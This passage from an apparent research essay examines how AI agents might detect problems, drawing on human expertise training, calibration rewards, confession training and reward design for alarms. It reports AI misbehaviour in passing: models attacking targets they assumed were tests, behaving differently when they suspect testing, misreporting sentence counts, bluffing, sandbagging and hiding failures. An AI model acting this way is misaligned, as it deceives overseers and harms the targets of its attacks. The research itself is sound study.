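The other explanation is that the model could judge the harm but did not use that judgment when choosing what to do next. This would be the same gap that RiskEval found with confidence, where GPT-5-nano reported its doubt when asked but answered anyway. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in much simpler settings. Its agents moved around small grid worlds described in text, and they often represented the state of the world and the value of their options more reliably than their moves reflected.

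When Okcu and colleagues transplanted the beginning of an agent's reasoning from one decision into another, the action followed the transplanted reasoning. If larger agents work the same way, a judgment about harm may have little influence unless it appears in the reasoning just before the action. A researcher's question puts the judgment there, but an agent working on a hacking exercise gets no such prompt. The trainee nurse, busy with the incubator's temperature, may have been in much the same position.

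Newer Claude models attacked less often in AISI's replays, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested. It is therefore hard to tell whether they gave more weight to the harm or recognised a situation where someone would be checking.

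## How could expert-style monitoring be built into models?

Most of the models in these experiments had no particular help with monitoring their work. People sometimes get such help from exercises meant to make them notice sooner that a plan or an explanation is failing. The exercises consist largely of instructions, so a developer could try something similar with a model. It therefore matters what the exercises improve in people.

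### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team about to start a project assumes that it has already failed badly. Each member writes down possible reasons, including ones they would normally be too polite to mention, and the team uses the combined list to strengthen the plan. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, argues that the exercise also makes the team more alert to early signs of trouble once the project is under way. That would be the most useful benefit for problem detection, but experiments on premortems have mostly measured other effects.

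Klein cites a 1989 experiment in which people imagined that an event had already happened. According to the review *The premortem*, they gave about 30% more reasons for the event, but the researchers did not check the quality of the reasons. The review also describes two later experiments. A 2010 experiment with 178 students found that a premortem lowered confidence in a flu lockdown plan about twice as much as listing the plan's drawbacks did. In a 2016 experiment, 101 experienced managers and engineers looked for risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that brainstormed, the premortem teams found more risks that experts rated as both creative and plausible, and they made better changes to the plan.

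Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found that students who imagined that a plan had failed lost confidence in it. Students who imagined that it had succeeded did not differ from a group that did an unrelated task.

Lower confidence is useful only if people act on it. In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021) ran four studies with 2,345 people, using tasks such as predicting basketball results and setting personal health goals. Premortems made people less confident, but also more likely to blame their imagined failures on luck and other things outside their control. They did no more to improve their results. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) found a similar lack of action among ten teams making video games, in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons why their game might fail. One of the main themes was that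 the design was too complex, but few teams then simplified it.

A premortem would probably add little if the agent only listed reasons for failure, since a model can list 17 of them in seconds. It might help more if the agent turned each reason into a check. For example, an agent about to move a customer database could imagine that the move failed because the backup was empty, and then look at the backup before deleting the original.

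### Being told that the explanation is wrong

*Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) describes a case of fixation in which two officers on a helicopter patrol explain away each anomaly separately. When they cannot see some of the bunkers on their map, they blame the snow, and when the hills look wrong, they blame the shadows. They are actually lost over enemy territory, and an enemy rocket hits them when they land to inspect a faulty engine.

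The crystal ball technique trains officers to question their explanation of a situation. The officer imagines that an infallible crystal ball has shown the current explanation to be wrong, and has to find another that fits the same evidence. The exercise can then be repeated with the new explanation. Each round exposes an assumption the officer had not noticed making, although the officer may still decide at the end that the original explanation was best.

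Cohen and colleagues compared 29 Army officers who had 90 minutes of training with eight who had none. They conclude that the trained officers gave more accurate arguments, though not significantly more of them. Fewer of the trained officers' statements were irrelevant, and on one problem their ratings were closer to those of experts. The training reduced a tendency to abandon an explanation too quickly on some problems and a tendency to keep it too long on others. It did not make officers less confident or cause them to overreact to new information. But the comparison group was small, and the researchers told the officers which explanation to assess, so the test did not measure how well they detected problems.

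In the crystal ball exercise, a model comes up with a rival explanation and compares it with its original one. This differs from telling a model to look for false assumptions, which made some small models object to many sound questions. When Claude Mythos 5 assumed that its targets were part of a test, the exercise would have required it to explain how the same evidence could arise if the targets were real. That might have helped, but models can also give up correct answers under pressure, so the prompt would have to let the model keep its original explanation.

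### Comparing judgments with an expert's

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, developed the method now known as ShadowBox. Trainees read an account of an incident that pauses at several points. At each pause, they rank a few options, such as which cue to watch most closely, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and work out what the experts noticed that they had missed.

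*The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) reports that newly promoted fire officers who saw experts' answers to training scenarios scored 86.9 for agreement with the experts on a final scenario, compared with 73.6 for officers who worked through the same scenarios without those answers. In Klein and Borders's own studies, marines' agreement with experts was 28% higher than a comparison group's after three hours of training, and soldiers' agreement was 21% higher after one hour.

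Both authors have ties to the company behind ShadowBox. The measure is agreement about options already listed, so a trainee who ranks "watch for white smoke" first has not shown that she would notice its absence at a fire.

The sepsis training at the Cincinnati hospital comes closer to the real skill. Militello says the team put ice around the mannequin's hands and feet because cold limbs are an important cue. One of the six scenarios was a heart rhythm disorder that looks like sepsis, so residents could not succeed by calling everything sepsis. Senior doctors thought that residents improved, and the hospital later missed several cases in units that had not received the training. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because nobody compared how often trained and untrained staff missed sepsis.

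The nearest counterpart for a model might be training on experts' comments. Nurses or engineers could read the record of an agent's work, mark where they would have started to worry, and explain why. Tsui's success in training a model on examples with corrections gives some reason to think this could work.

### Writing down what should happen next

Developers could also have agents write down a prediction of the result before each action and compare it with the actual result afterwards.

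Suppose an agent removes duplicates from a list of 10,000 customers and expects to lose between 100 and 500 entries. The tool replies "done", an ordinary message that no score for unusual text would flag. The agent's expectation still gives it a reason to count the remaining entries, and if 4,000 are gone, it has found an anomaly.

A prediction can be useful even when it comes from the wrong frame. If the trainee nurse had written down that the baby's temperature would rise once she turned up the heat, she would have had evidence against her explanation when the temperature kept falling.

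The evidence that this would work in models is indirect. Asking a coding agent about relevance made it use more of the planted solutions, but the agent had not made a prediction.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that agents should maintain a predictive model of how their surroundings respond to their actions. This model would have to predict the surroundings, not the agent's own text. The agent would improve the model as results came in, choose some actions for what they would reveal, and keep what it learned after the observations had left its context. The paper presents no experiment and leaves open whether a language model could do some of this within its context.

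Older work on artificial curiosity found that an agent rewarded for being surprised may get stuck watching random noise, such as static on a television, because it can never learn to predict the noise. Similarly, an agent that reported every surprise would keep reporting random file names in a log. One remedy is to reward the agent for getting better at predicting, which it cannot do with static.

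False alarms also add up over a long task. If the comparison wrongly finds a mismatch at 2% of steps, an agent will raise about four false alarms in 200 steps, and has a 98% chance of raising at least one. A user who gets all of them will soon stop reading them. The agent could investigate first and report only what it cannot explain. If this rules out nine in ten false alarms, the user gets about one every two or three tasks. But the agent can also wrongly dismiss a real problem.

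The agent must also be able to accept evidence that nothing is wrong. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) describes a test of whether models could judge a source's honesty from a record of checks. Three large models reliably lowered their trust when a check failed, but did not reliably raise it when a check passed. Their verdicts on honest sources depended on irrelevant details, such as which letter stood for "honest". The models had to answer in a single token, and might have done better with room to reason.

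### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence accurately by changing the reward. The model gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between that score and its stated confidence *q*. If its real chance of being right is *p*, its expected reward is

*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, *q*, equals its probability of being right, *p*. A model that is right 70% of the time earns 0.49 on average if it states 70%, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. When its confidence is accurate, the expected reward is *p*², so being right more often still increases the reward. In 2025, Mehul Damani and colleagues trained a small model with this kind of reward, and its calibration improved greatly without a loss of accuracy.

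Such training should make confidence thresholds more useful, but it would not teach a household agent to mention the puddle.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model for admitting its faults. After answering, a specially trained version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a separate report that listed the instructions the answer should have followed, judged whether the answer had followed each one, and mentioned any uncertainties. Another model scored the report for honesty alone, and this score had no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that had cheated could therefore keep the reward it got by cheating and earn a second one by admitting it.

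In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled its sentences "(12)" or "(18)" even though the counts were wrong, then admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This percentage is of all cases, not just those with violations. If the model had broken its instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 11% of its violations.

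Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compared a later version before and after training. Training made the model much more likely to admit bad behavior clearly but changed little when it had behaved well, so the model had not simply learned to confess to everything. However, it got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly in borderline cases where it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain why.

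Barak and colleagues think the method works because an honest admission is easier to produce than a convincing lie, and easier for the judge to check. A critic in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that a false claim that the answer is fine is as hard to check as the answer itself.

The more serious limit for self-monitoring is that nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised its mistake. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may confess honestly to what developers ask about but leave out problems they never thought of. Confessions therefore seem to help models report problems more than notice them.

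### What the developers' documents ask for

Anthropic and OpenAI train their models using published documents that describe how the models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude treats some of Claude's own conclusions as warning signs. If Claude's reasoning leads it into serious conflict with values that most people share, it should suspect that the reasoning has gone wrong. If it finds itself persuaded to help someone gain outsized power, it should suspect manipulation. Under the constitution, Claude should also be especially careful about concluding that a situation is not real, and should consider what would be at stake if it were real.

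Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should be more cautious when the stakes are higher. It should express uncertainty when this would affect what the user does, and consider how much harm a wrong answer could do. It should also weigh the drawbacks of making a wrong assumption against those of asking.

Anthropic's warning signs could help with fixation. Someone who starts with a mistaken view of a situation may find each step of an argument convincing, so rechecking the steps will not help. The warning signs concern the argument's conclusion, so a model can apply them without finding the faulty step.

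There is little direct evidence of how much such passages change behaviour. Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project about six months after Anthropic published its warning about treating situations as unreal. That is discouraging, but we can't tell from one incident whether the model would have behaved worse without the warning. Instructions in a prompt can have large effects, as the line about authorised actions did in the reservation tests.

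An experiment in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (Feng, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) suggests which rules survive training. The researchers taught a small model to say "Thanks for the question" in some of its answers, then trained it further on a task where the phrase earned no reward. When no rule governed the phrase, its final frequency ranged from 0% to 90% across repeated runs. When the model had learned to use it only after a particular marker in the prompt, it still followed the rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 runs. If this holds for larger models, guidance should work best when it names something the model can easily recognise, such as a request to delete a backup, rather than something harder to recognise, such as a faulty line of reasoning.

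### Who tells the model whether an alarm was worth raising?

Training usually gives a model feedback on its answers, but seldom on whether an alarm was worth raising. Even declining to answer can look bad on a test that counts only right answers. In an example from OpenAI, its o4-mini model got 24% of a set of factual questions right and 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, despite making almost three times as many errors.

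Feng and colleagues tested what happens to a useful report when the reward ignores it. They began with a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that often admitted when it had failed to solve an arithmetic puzzle. They then rewarded it only for solving puzzles, and repeated this training 20 times:

| | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 34% | 49% |
| Failures admitted | 26% | 90% |

After this training, the models admitted 63% of their failures on average, compared with 68% before it. The reward left this behavior to chance more than it taught the models to hide failures. Even tiny rounding differences in the computation could determine whether a model usually or rarely admitted failure. A developer who trained one model and checked only its accuracy would not know how often it admitted failure.

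A penalty for drifting from the starting model on failed attempts more than halved the spread, but also lowered the small models' success rate. Directly rewarding admissions can also work, but only while the model still makes some admissions. The problem is not universal, since the spread was not as large in smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models.

These results concern admitting failure, so applying them to unsolicited reports is an inference. Feedback on such reports is probably even scarcer, because the value of a warning, unlike the answer to a puzzle, depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an agent warns about a puddle and the owner mops it up, there is no fire, whether or not the puddle would have caused one. Kahneman and Klein list feedback among the conditions for skilled intuition, and the model would get almost none here.

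Simulations could provide feedback for training this kind of monitoring, because their builders know which hazards are real. In a simulated household, for example, developers could reward agents for warning about growing hazards and penalise them for warning about harmless changes.

Developers would still have to decide how much to reward a correct alarm. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied this with two small coding models that classified short programs as correct or buggy. The answer "correct" was never checked and always earned a fixed reward *b*. The answer "buggy" earned *r* if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed, and nothing otherwise.

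If a proportion *p* of the model's examples are valid, reporting a bug earns *pr* on average and keeping quiet about it earns *b*. Honest reports should therefore survive training when *pr*/*b* is above 1. That is roughly what happened, but there was also an upper limit:

| *pr*/*b* | After training |
|---|---|
| Well below 1 | The models called buggy programs correct |
| 2 | They reported bugs, and recognised correct programs about as often as before |
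| 3 | They reported bugs, but also called about half of the correct programs buggy |

For one of the models, *p* was 0.735, so the reward for a correct alarm had to be at least 1.36 times the reward for answering "correct". When it was about 4.1 times as large, false alarms became common. Comparing the rewards alone does not predict this, because "correct" always earns more on a correct program. The false alarms appear because training the model to report bugs in some programs also makes it more likely to report them in others.

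In a related logic task, a model learned to bluff instead of reporting honestly because the reward was too small. Its activations still contained the right verdict, which a classifier could read.

The alarms in these experiments came with proof that a computer could check. A nurse who says that a baby doesn't look right has no such proof, and neither does an agent that has noticed something odd but cannot yet say what it means. Rewarding only proven alarms would probably teach the model to wait until it had identified the problem, but the purpose of problem detection is to raise concern before then.
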